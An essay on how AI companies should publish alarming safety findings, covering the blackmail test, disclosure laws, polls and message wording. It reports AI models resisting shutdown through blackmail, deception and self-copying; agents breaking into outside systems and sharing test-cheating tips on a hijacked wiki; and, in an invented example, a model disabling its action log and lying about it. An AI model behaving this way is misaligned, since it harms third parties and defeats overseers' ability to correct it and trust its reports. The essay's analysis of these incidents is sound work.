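David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has criticised Anthropic's follow-up study of blackmail. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he says the researchers rewrote the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing" result. He also says the model was following instructions, not scheming, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

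The researchers acknowledge rewriting the prompts. Aengus Lynch, a co-author of *Agentic Misalignment*, described trying hundreds of prompts to make Claude blackmail someone, according to *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. *Agentic Misalignment* also explains how the testers closed off ethical alternatives, for example by implying that employees had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was unreachable. They wanted any misbehaviour to take a single form so that they could count it and compare models.

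Rewriting a prompt until it works does inflate the result. If testers try 200 prompts and report only the one that produces the most blackmail, readers learn little about how the model behaves with the other 199. Lynch answers that the prompts developed on Claude also worked on other companies' models. The study largely supports him, though the rates varied widely. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in only 15%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did with that prompt, but its rate rose to 12% after the testers added a little to it. So the behaviour isn't peculiar to Claude, though the scenario didn't force every model into it.

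Sacks's claim that the models were following instructions is weaker. The testers never told a model to blackmail anyone. In some versions they gave it no particular goal and only let it discover that a better model would replace it, and they still saw harmful behaviour. The harmful behaviour disappeared when they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, so the threat evidently mattered, even though the scenario was contrived.

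Test results can also become more alarming when people retell them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a London lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, spoke about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server. Hinton concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Apollo Research ran the test, and the transcripts show that a human had told the chatbot to care about its goal. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, told Fortune (2025), "We're not making anything up." That can be true of the transcripts even if Hinton misinterpreted them.

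*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests as a way to find out whether a behaviour exists and what brings it out, not how common it is. The essay also suggests measuring how long people take to elicit the behaviour. This would largely answer Sacks, because the 200 attempts would become part of the result. A model that blackmails someone on the first attempt is more worrying than one that needs weeks of work by a skilled tester.

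### Trust and sincerity

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not much, and 45% had none.

Far more people think the warnings are sincere. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of the 2,064 adults in Politico's September poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If both polls represent the public accurately, at least 24% of adults (50 + 74 − 100) consider these leaders sincere but have little or no trust in them. These views are compatible because a person can be honest about a danger but unfit to manage it.

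Many people who distrust the companies still worry about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47% held both views.

The public trusts AI scientists somewhat more than executives, but less than other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, published in PNAS Nexus, in which Americans rated scientists on five-point scales between 2023 and 2025. AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists. The researchers attribute the negative views mainly to worry that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. Political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists, so people who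 reject climate warnings because of their politics may be more receptive to warnings about AI.

Distrust of this kind could even make a warning more believable. Someone who thinks a company is careless and hides its mistakes has good reason to take notice when it admits one, while someone who thinks it exaggerates its products' powers has reason to discount the admission. Quinnipiac's question does not distinguish between these two views. Politico's 26% is the nearest available estimate of how many people suspect exaggeration, but its question was about warnings of extinction, and people may judge a test result or a break-in differently.

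### Discounting a warning without denying it

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recommends almost entirely discounting AI companies' claims until outsiders can verify them. He says what evidence would change his mind, so his position is not denial.

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how large such a discount should be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would do serious harm in ordinary use. The company then publishes an alarming report. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how likely the company would have been to publish the report if the model were safe.

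The table compares two hypothetical companies, each with 100 models, 20 of them dangerous. Both publish an alarming report on 80% of their dangerous models. The selective company also publishes one on 20% of its safe models, while the company that courts attention does so on 70%.

| | Selective company | Company that courts attention |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with an alarming report | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
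| Safe models with an alarming report | 16 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Chance that a model with a report is dangerous | 16/32 = 50% | 16/72 ≈ 22% |
| Chance that a model without a report is dangerous | 4/68 ≈ 6% | 4/28 ≈ 14% |

An alarming report from the selective company is four times as likely when the model is dangerous as when it is not, so it raises the reader's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 50%. The other company's report is only slightly more likely when the model is dangerous (0.8 against 0.7), so it raises that probability to about 22%. Both responses are rational. The two readers disagree about the company, and evidence about it could settle their disagreement.

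The marketing and contrivance objections both imply a higher figure for safe models. A company that profits from alarm will publish alarming results more often, and a team that rewrites its prompt 200 times may get a frightening result from almost any model. A reader can accept either objection without concluding that the model is safe, because even in the second column the report raises the estimate slightly.

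The last row of the table helps to identify denial. If the absence of an alarming report would reassure a reader, its presence must worry them at least a little, because their estimates in the two cases have to average out to the 20% they started with. Someone who would take silence as a sign of safety but dismisses every alarming report as meaningless breaks this rule, and so does a reader who makes up a new reason to discount each report after reading it. Tom, the invented respondent who objected that the blackmail test was staged, could guard against this by deciding in advance how much a real break-in would change his mind.

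Nobody knows the right figures. A reader might guess that a company would publish alarming results on 70% of its safe models, then look through its system cards and find that the share is much lower. Deciding whether each model was safe would be harder.

### False alarms and warning fatigue

Companies publish new test results with almost every major model, so people may come to dismiss them as false alarms. Weather researchers have studied this possibility most closely with tornadoes, because roughly three in four American tornado warnings have been false.

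Studies of false alarms have produced conflicting results. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and two colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states for a 2019 paper, the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Respondents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied hurricane evacuations in the Carolinas in 1996, likewise found that earlier false alarms played little part in people's decisions.

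Deaths are a more important measure than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully adjust for. False alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the fable suggests.

A 2015 laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn points to a partial remedy. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes proved to be a false alarm. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. If people are told there is a 30% chance of ice, a warm night doesn't give them a reason to stop trusting the forecaster.

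#### Whether a staged test can be a false alarm

The blackmail result was more like a crash test than a tornado warning. A tornado warning covers a particular place and period, so anyone can check whether a tornado came, but the blackmail result made no such prediction. If a crash test decapitates the dummy and every driver of that car then gets home safely for a year, the test was still correct about what happens in a crash at that speed. It would be misleading only if the test conditions had no bearing on real crashes, which is the contrivance objection again.

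The absence of harm still matters because it is evidence about how often the dangerous conditions occur. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no real case of a model acting against its employer the way the models in its study had, so Sacks was right to mention the lack of real cases. The Hugging Face break-in showed that models can harm a real company without anyone asking them to, but it was not a case of the blackmail scenario, since it involved neither blackmail nor a threat to replace a model.

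Readers may see staged tests as false alarms. Someone who read only a headline about Claude blackmailing people might expect real cases to follow, and might trust the next headline less when none did. The headline would have caused this loss of trust, because the test was not a prediction that real cases would occur.

The problem is worse for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to credit the forecasters if it happened. Even if a forecast correctly puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will later see it as a false alarm.

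#### Fatigue without false alarms

*Warning fatigue* can also mean growing tired of accurate warnings. A person with this kind of fatigue disengages without changing their mind about the danger.

Public attention to AI warnings has not simply declined over time. Ball points out that Coxon said nothing new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014 and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned of it repeatedly. Yet Coxon's posts reached a far larger audience than those earlier warnings, when they should have reached a smaller one if repetition alone wore people out. Public interest had faded after the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it can evidently return. But views measure only attention, and someone who has heard the same warning for ten years may read it again and still dismiss it. No published study appears to have tested this by following the same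 people through a series of AI disclosures.

### Independent confirmation

Outside confirmation can persuade people who discount what a company publishes about itself. Suppose the reader who put the chance that the model is dangerous at 22% hears that an independent laboratory has found the same danger. If that finding is four times as likely when the model is dangerous as when it is safe, the reader's estimate should rise to about 53%. If the laboratory only repeats the company's figures, the estimate should stay near 22%.

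The Hugging Face incident was unusually well confirmed. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, when it did not know whose model was behind it. It had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products, though a company whose defences have failed may prefer to describe its attacker as formidable. METR and Redwood Research later corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked, which makes their report more credible than if they had simply endorsed that account. But they were not fully independent, because they needed OpenAI's cooperation to study what its agents had done.

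There is less outside evidence on blackmail. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI agent's shutdown, and all seven acted deceptively to protect that agent. This behaviour is related, but the researchers did not repeat the blackmail test, although Anthropic released its code so that others could. Replicating the results would answer anyone who suspects the company of inflating its rates, but it would not answer Sacks's objection that the scenario is contrived. For that, outside testers would need to design more realistic scenarios.

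Independent checks can also make a company's claims less alarming. Newport cites early tests by security researchers as a sign that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might be little more than a retuned version of an earlier model.

It is unclear how much outside confirmation changes public opinion. Participants in Engagious' August focus groups took the danger seriously after hearing about the break-in, although METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings. If the break-in convinced them, an incident with a real victim can be persuasive even without an expert review. Few people will read a 91-page report, so the findings are more likely to reach the public through journalists and legislators' staff, who can cite them when someone calls the incident a publicity stunt.

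## Whether the danger of fatalism is a reason to publish less

Most people who see a headline about a dangerous AI test can do little about it alone. A company might therefore decide to show such results only to people who can use them. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Publicity about alarming results makes people afraid.
2. The public can do little about the danger.
3. People who are afraid and feel unable to do anything become fatalistic.
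4. Fatalistic people put less pressure on companies and governments to make AI safer.
5. Therefore, companies should show alarming results only to experts and regulators.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is roughly true of people who read the warnings. In experiments, messages about an AI catastrophe usually made people think the danger was greater. It is less true of the public as a whole, since many people never heard about the Hugging Face break-in.

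The second and fourth premises conflict, because public pressure is worth protecting only if the public can do something. If the public can do little, fatalism is bad for the people who feel it but hardly matters for AI safety. To keep both premises, a defender has to read the second as a claim about individuals, who can each do little even though a million of them could change the law.

The argument then depends mostly on the third premise, the weakest of the four. That premise now means that people who feel powerless alone will conclude that everyone is powerless together. Leo is a counterexample, because he thinks his own vote is useless but a million votes are not. So were most of the resigned people in the 2022 privacy survey, who still wanted Congress to act. Health experiments suggest that a warning is usually weaker without a remedy, but not that it backfires. The premise may be true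 of some people, especially after a long run of bad news, but nobody has shown that it is true of most.

The fourth premise is plausible for any one fatalist, but pressure depends on how many people act in total. Suppose 1,000 people read about a break-in, and 40 of them would have written to a senator about AI anyway. If the news makes 10 of those 40 give up and prompts 25 others to write, the senator gets 55 letters instead of 40.

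The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true. A company worried about readers feeling powerless could publish the result along with what people can do about it. Withholding the result also takes away people's reason to apply the pressure that the argument is meant to protect, since Nina can't ask for inspections in response to a break-in she has never heard of. Publishing less makes sense only if experts and regulators can manage the danger without public demand and the results stay secret.

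### An incident that OpenAI kept quiet

One incident is a useful test of both conditions. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a largely dormant German wiki and used it for about two months as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). Satter reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet. The public found out on September 4 from Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to say nothing, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company confirmed the incident a day later and said such events called for more transparency.

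#### Trust

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the leak gave people a reason to wonder what else it had not published. No study appears to have measured how much trust the company lost, but the earlier example of the selective company shows why a reader should care. A model from that company without an alarming report had about a 6% chance of being dangerous. If a leak reveals that the company reports on only 40% of its dangerous models, not 80%, the chance rises to about 16% (12 of the 76 models without a report), and the lack of a report becomes less reassuring even for the company's safe models.

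#### Researchers and legislators

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Goldman quotes, said in 2025 that the people who need information about a model are those who, like him, try to keep track of the technology so that it doesn't cause major unintended harm. He called them "a minority in the world". His remark is weak support for publishing less, because a company can't send its results only to that minority without knowing in advance who belongs to it. Two outside researchers found the German wiki by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*.

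Experts who rely on a company for access may have to accept its conditions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded to the Hugging Face break-in. Their report was still valuable, but readers needed other sources to learn about OpenAI's own failures.

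Legislators depend on publication too. After the break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer. A September 9 letter about OpenAI's agents from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) drew on outside researchers' findings about the wiki and on the company's published admission that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable". Companies could instead brief legislators in private, which would help them draft a bill, but the legislators could not explain to voters why it was needed.

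#### The public's claim to know

People also have a claim to know about risks that others impose on them, however they will react. A doctor who hides a diagnosis because the patient might despair wrongs the patient, even if the doctor is right about the despair. AI companies have a weaker excuse than the doctor, because they create the danger and because the owner of a website that agents take over never agreed to take part in a test. The claim covers how serious a danger is and who caused it, but not instructions for repeating an attack. Someone like Carol, who would rather not know, can skip the article, but withholding the result makes that choice for everyone.

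#### Political efficacy

Secrecy may cause the fatalism it is supposed to prevent. People who suspect that companies hide their worst results have little reason to think that they, or their representatives, could influence what happens. News that a company refused to answer Congress might lower external efficacy, as articles about an unresponsive government did in Hart and Feldman's climate experiment. No study appears to have tested whether secrecy about AI has this effect, so the objection is about as speculative as the third premise, but a company that takes the risk of fatalism from publishing seriously should also take the risk from secrecy seriously.

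### Whether backlash teaches companies to say less

A better reason to worry about publicity is its effect on the companies. If two companies find that their models will blackmail people and only one publishes, that company gets the bad press while its rival still learns from the result. Goldman describes heavy criticism of Anthropic in May 2025, including over a test in which Claude reported its user's wrongdoing to the authorities. Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber had told her that the company wanted a "race to the top" in which openness pushed others to be safer. Punishing the most open company could instead discourage companies from being open.

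The evidence from 2025 does not show that the reaction to Anthropic's blackmail result led companies to publish less. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March, and a governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Both happened before Anthropic published its result, so the reaction to it cannot have caused them. They show that companies were already willing to publish system cards late or not at all.

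Since then, disclosure has sometimes encouraged more disclosure. Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Mission Local reports that Meta has also publicised unauthorised access by its agents. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary procedure for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

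The wiki is a counterexample. OpenAI had seen in July how much criticism an admission could bring, so fear of a backlash may have contributed to its silence. The company says it stayed silent because it considered the wiki similar to cases it had already shared, and because the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web describes the pattern as publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances.

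This problem is an argument for making disclosure compulsory. If every company has to publish, none looks worse than its rivals just for doing so. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state AI safety law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### What companies must publish

By late 2026, large AI companies had to publish something, but they still had a lot of discretion over the kinds of results that make headlines. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* calls mandatory transparency the right starting point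 for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
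|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | Applies to companies that signed it |
| What companies publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to authorities | Risk summaries for models in internal use; critical safety incidents | Much the same as in California | The full model report; serious incidents |
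| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public must learn about incidents | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 | Anonymised totals each year from 2028 | Nothing |

Both state laws place their fullest publication duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A system card can serve as the required report on a new model. SB 53 requires companies to publish the report no later than they release the model, so publishing a card as late as Google did would now be illegal for a model above the threshold. OpenAI also could no longer skip the report by saying a model was not "frontier", because the law defines that term by computing power.

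The laws do less to guarantee that the public hears about alarming behaviour. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Blackmailing one fictional engineer falls far short of that, so Anthropic could probably leave a similar result out of its report today. The company also wouldn't have to report it to the state as an incident, because the law counts a model's deception of its developer only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

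The Hugging Face break-in was real, but it didn't require a report either. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

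SB 53 is also weakest on models in internal use, where the events of 2026 suggest it should be strong. An amendment removed risk assessments for these models from the public disclosure requirements and made them confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Under the current law, the public would see OpenAI's general approach to the risks of internal models, but not its assessment of the unreleased prototype that took part in the break-in.

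The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that signed it to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted model report, unless national security law requires redactions. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An occupied wiki doesn't fit these categories neatly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU anyway. The Commission confirmed this only after the Reuters story and would not say when it had received the report.

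### Full, delayed and confidential publication

SB 53 is meant partly to produce evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early but leave society exposed if they wait. How much evidence the public gets depends on the disclosure arrangement, and the Hugging Face break-in is a good case for comparing three of them.

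With **full publication**, a company releases what it knows as soon as it knows it. OpenAI published its first notice two days after the alert that led it to discover the break-in, so Anthropic could search its own records sooner. But later reports had to correct the motive that the notice gave for the attack. Publishing technical details immediately could also help attackers before other companies have fixed the same weakness.

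Delaying publication would reduce both problems. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before they publish. If OpenAI had waited until its August report, readers would have learned about the danger, its likely cause and the planned remedies together. This arrangement best addresses the worry about fatalism, since a credible remedy makes a warning more effective. But Anthropic and Congress would have found out five weeks later. A company that sets its own deadline can also keep extending it, which is the main weakness of a voluntary framework like OpenAI's.

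**Confidential reporting with a public summary** is closest to what people who argue for restraint recommend. It can give regulators details that no company would publish, such as an unredacted account of a model's weaknesses, but the public may learn very little. Suppose California announces in its first annual summary only that developers reported three critical safety incidents. A worried reader would not know what happened, which companies were responsible or whether anyone had fixed the problems, and so would have nothing specific to ask a senator for. If fear without a remedy does breed fatalism, such a summary could be worse than a full report.

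Regulators can require both confidential reporting and publication. A company could report an incident confidentially within days, then publish an account by a deadline the regulator sets, leaving out only what would help an attacker. The regulator could shorten the delay when other companies or the public needed to act at once. Such a rule would have made OpenAI disclose the wiki without a leak, if it covered incidents of that size.

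According to Wiley, the New York office that will oversee the RAISE Act may require companies to publish more, including information after a critical safety incident. But the act defines such incidents much as California does. If New York interprets the definition as California does, a company whose agents carry out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face will still not have to tell the public.

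## How to word a disclosure so that it informs public pressure

A company can publish an alarming result without telling readers enough to know what to ask for. Nina could not have written a useful letter from a headline about blackmail, and she won't be able to write one from California's anonymised totals either. She needs a short account that lets her judge how serious a result is and which decisions are still open.

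### What a public summary should contain

According to *Sociodemographic and Psychosocial Profiles of Multi-Media Use for Risk Communication*, flood and storm warnings usually identify their source, describe the hazard and its consequences, give the place and time, and advise people what to do. Researchers cited in *What it Takes to Get Passed On* concluded that the content and style of official messages matter most in getting people to protect themselves in time. But people can't evacuate to escape a badly aligned AI model, so the guidance in an AI disclosure has to concern a decision that someone else will make.

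A summary should begin with what the model did. It should report that "the agent copied a password" before offering an interpretation that may change, such as "the agent wanted to escape." OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem and only later as misaligned behaviour. A company that publishes early should therefore date its findings and mark the ones it may have to revise. OpenAI did part of this in July, when it called its findings preliminary and added dated updates.

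Readers also need to know how realistic the test was, preferably from the first sentence, because many will read no further. This includes whether the people and emails were fictional, which safeguards were off, and whether the public can use the version the company tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, includes a question about whether testers also tried earlier versions and left those results out.

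A count means little without a total. "The model lied 36 times" could describe 36 runs out of 40 or out of 40,000, so the company should report the number of runs and how many prompts its testers tried. Even a result of zero needs a total. A clean result from 300 independent runs doesn't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, because a model that lies in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of producing no lies in 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

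A company should report what it has changed, because a working fix is the best evidence that people can reduce the danger. It should repeat the test after the fix and publish both results. It should also say what remains unsolved, or readers may assume the fix has ended the danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that companies' reports often fail to convey the tests' limits and uncertainty.

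Finally, a summary should say who can act, what decision they can make, and by when, because a comment that arrives after the vote can't influence it. In Engagious' focus groups, conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, so naming the decision may also widen support. If no legislature or agency has a decision pending, the company should say so and name the body that could make one.

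All of this can fit on one page. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table that quantifies a medicine's benefits and harms. In randomised trials, people given the box understood the medicine better and made more informed choices than people given the standard information. One of the box's inventors co-wrote the article, but the trials are still a good reason to test a similar format for AI.

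OpenAI's August summary of the Hugging Face incident has most of these parts, though it is much longer than a page:

| Part | What OpenAI published in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| What the models did | They communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems |
| How realistic the test was | The break-in was real, but the models ran with reduced safeguards; with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |
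| How often, out of what | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198; no overall rate of attacks on outside systems |
| What changed | Stricter isolation, more monitoring and new rules for responding to alerts |
| What remains unsolved | Its largest planned training run was on hold until it had more evidence of alignment |
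| Who can act, how and by when | AI companies and security professionals; no public decision and no deadline |

The figure of 198 tasks is useful because it suggests that agents misbehaved mostly when they could find no legitimate solution. An outsider can then ask a company specifically whether it lets its models stop when a task is impossible. The last row is the weakest because even someone who read the whole account would know what OpenAI planned to do but not how to influence it.

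### One invented result in three versions

The company, model, test result and bill in this example are all invented. Each version begins with the same paragraph:

> During a test in a fictional office, our newest AI model switched off the software that records its actions, then told its supervisor that the software had crashed. It did this in 36 of 300 runs. In real use, a model that did this could cause serious damage before anyone noticed.

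Version A, *threat only*, stops there. Version B, *threat with reassurance*, continues:

> We take this result very seriously. Our engineers are working on the problem, and we are confident that they will solve it.

Version C, *threat with a true account of who can act*, continues differently:

> We have moved the recording software to a separate computer. In 300 new runs the model never managed to switch it off, but it tried in 31, and we do not know how to stop it from trying. The law does not require other companies to make this change. On March 14 a state senate committee will vote on a bill that would require it. Residents can send the committee comments until March 7. The bill would make this behaviour easier to catch but would not prevent it.

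The theories of Janis, Leventhal, Rogers and Witte give somewhat different predictions:

| Theory | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janis: fear as a drive | Readers remain afraid and relieve the fear by playing down the danger | The reassurance relieves their fear, so they do nothing | Commenting relieves their fear, if they think it might work |
| Leventhal: parallel responses | Readers may avoid the subject and also look for something to do | They feel calmer, but may still act if they think the danger remains | They may comment and then avoid the news |
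| Rogers: protection motivation | Weak intention to act, more avoidance | Less avoidance, but still little intention to act | The strongest intention, unless commenting seems too much trouble |
| Witte: extended parallel process | Fear control | Trusting readers lose interest; distrustful ones control their fear, perhaps through anger at the company | Danger control, if commenting seems easy enough and the bill useful enough |

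All four favour version C, but they differ on how much damage version A would do. The health experiments suggest that A would be weaker than C but not harmful. That finding doesn't fully apply here, because even a health leaflet with no efficacy information usually recommends something, such as a vaccination. Version A recommends nothing, so a reader who wanted to act would have to work out how.

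The effect of Version B probably depends most on trust in the company. Readers who trust it may stop worrying about an unsolved problem. Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, so B might affect them much as A does.

None of the theories was designed to predict fatalism. Version C at least contains evidence against fatalism, because moving the software worked. A fatalist could reply that the model still tried to switch the software off, and that the next model may succeed.

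### When no known remedy is enough

Version C was easy to write because its invented danger had a partial remedy. An honest writer can't offer a repair that worked in 300 runs for the danger Hubinger described, superintelligence that nobody knows how to align. People may still be able to act, but showing that they can doesn't show that their actions would be enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The company moved it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than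 a few months apart.

A day later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published a much smaller estimate. Their model of AI progress found that the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though they think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimated effect is small because Anthropic delayed one large training run but did not stop its research, so much of the work that leads to more capable models continued.

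Both descriptions can be right, because six weeks is a long time to give a competitor and two or three days is little time to solve alignment. The delay is strong evidence that a leading company can choose to slow down, which counts against the claim that AI development is unstoppable, but it isn't evidence that such a delay would make superintelligence safe.

Forecasts for other measures allow a comparison. Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

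| Measure | Is it available? | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Yes; Anthropic has done it | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Yes; Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Only as a proposal | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; superintelligence: 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

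The estimates for the waits assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Both sets of forecasts also come from one model, so they don't confirm each other. But they are useful for judging whether the measures would suffice. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that these waits would not add that much time.

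#### Whether to publish the estimate

If Anthropic were writing a one-page summary of the delay for the public, it would have good reasons to leave out the estimate of two to three days. The estimate rests on many uncertain assumptions, and readers may mistake it for a measurement. It also covers only one benefit, the later arrival of dangerous capabilities. If the six weeks of work prevent someone from stealing the AI model's weights, the delay will have been worth far more than two days. And readers who learn that a large sacrifice achieved so little might decide that no sacrifice is worth making.

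The case for publishing the number is stronger. The forecasters had already made it public, so a reader who found it later might wonder why the company had left it out. The number also helps people choose what to ask for. Someone who knows only that Anthropic delayed a training run might ask OpenAI to do the same, even though a permanent waiting period would probably achieve more. The effect on morale is uncertain. In the climate survey, people who thought others were unwilling to act were more politically engaged.

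Some critics who consider the measures inadequate have become more demanding. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to a driver who slows down slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and tells him to stop the car. Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless, but he clearly doesn't think action is pointless. He was already committed to the issue, though, and a newcomer might react differently.

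Anthropic should therefore publish the estimate along with what it leaves out. An invented example:

> We have delayed training our next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Outside forecasters estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Their estimate excludes any benefit from the security work. They expect longer waiting periods to have a larger effect, but nobody has shown that any of these measures would be enough.

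Inadequate measures can add up, so a fatalist would be wrong to take the last sentence as proof that nothing matters. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10%. A measure that cut it by a fifth would bring it down to 8%, and another that cut the remaining risk by a quarter would bring it down to 6%. Neither measure would make people safe, but together they would remove two-fifths of the risk. A writer shouldn't use this argument to defend measures that are just for show, because those don't reduce the risk.

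### Informing and manipulating

A company that words a message to prevent fatalism is trying to influence its readers and could easily go too far. In *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022) describe a continuum from information through persuasion and manipulation to coercion. They consider a message manipulative if it spreads falsehoods or withholds important information to direct people's choices. Their warning signs include alarming words without numbers, missing denominators, and attempts to create fear or urgency.

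By this standard, people could manipulate readers about the training delay in either direction by omitting the fact most likely to change readers' minds. A company might write that it had "paused to keep the world safe" and leave out the estimate, while a campaigner for a ban might write that the pause "bought two days" and leave out the security work.

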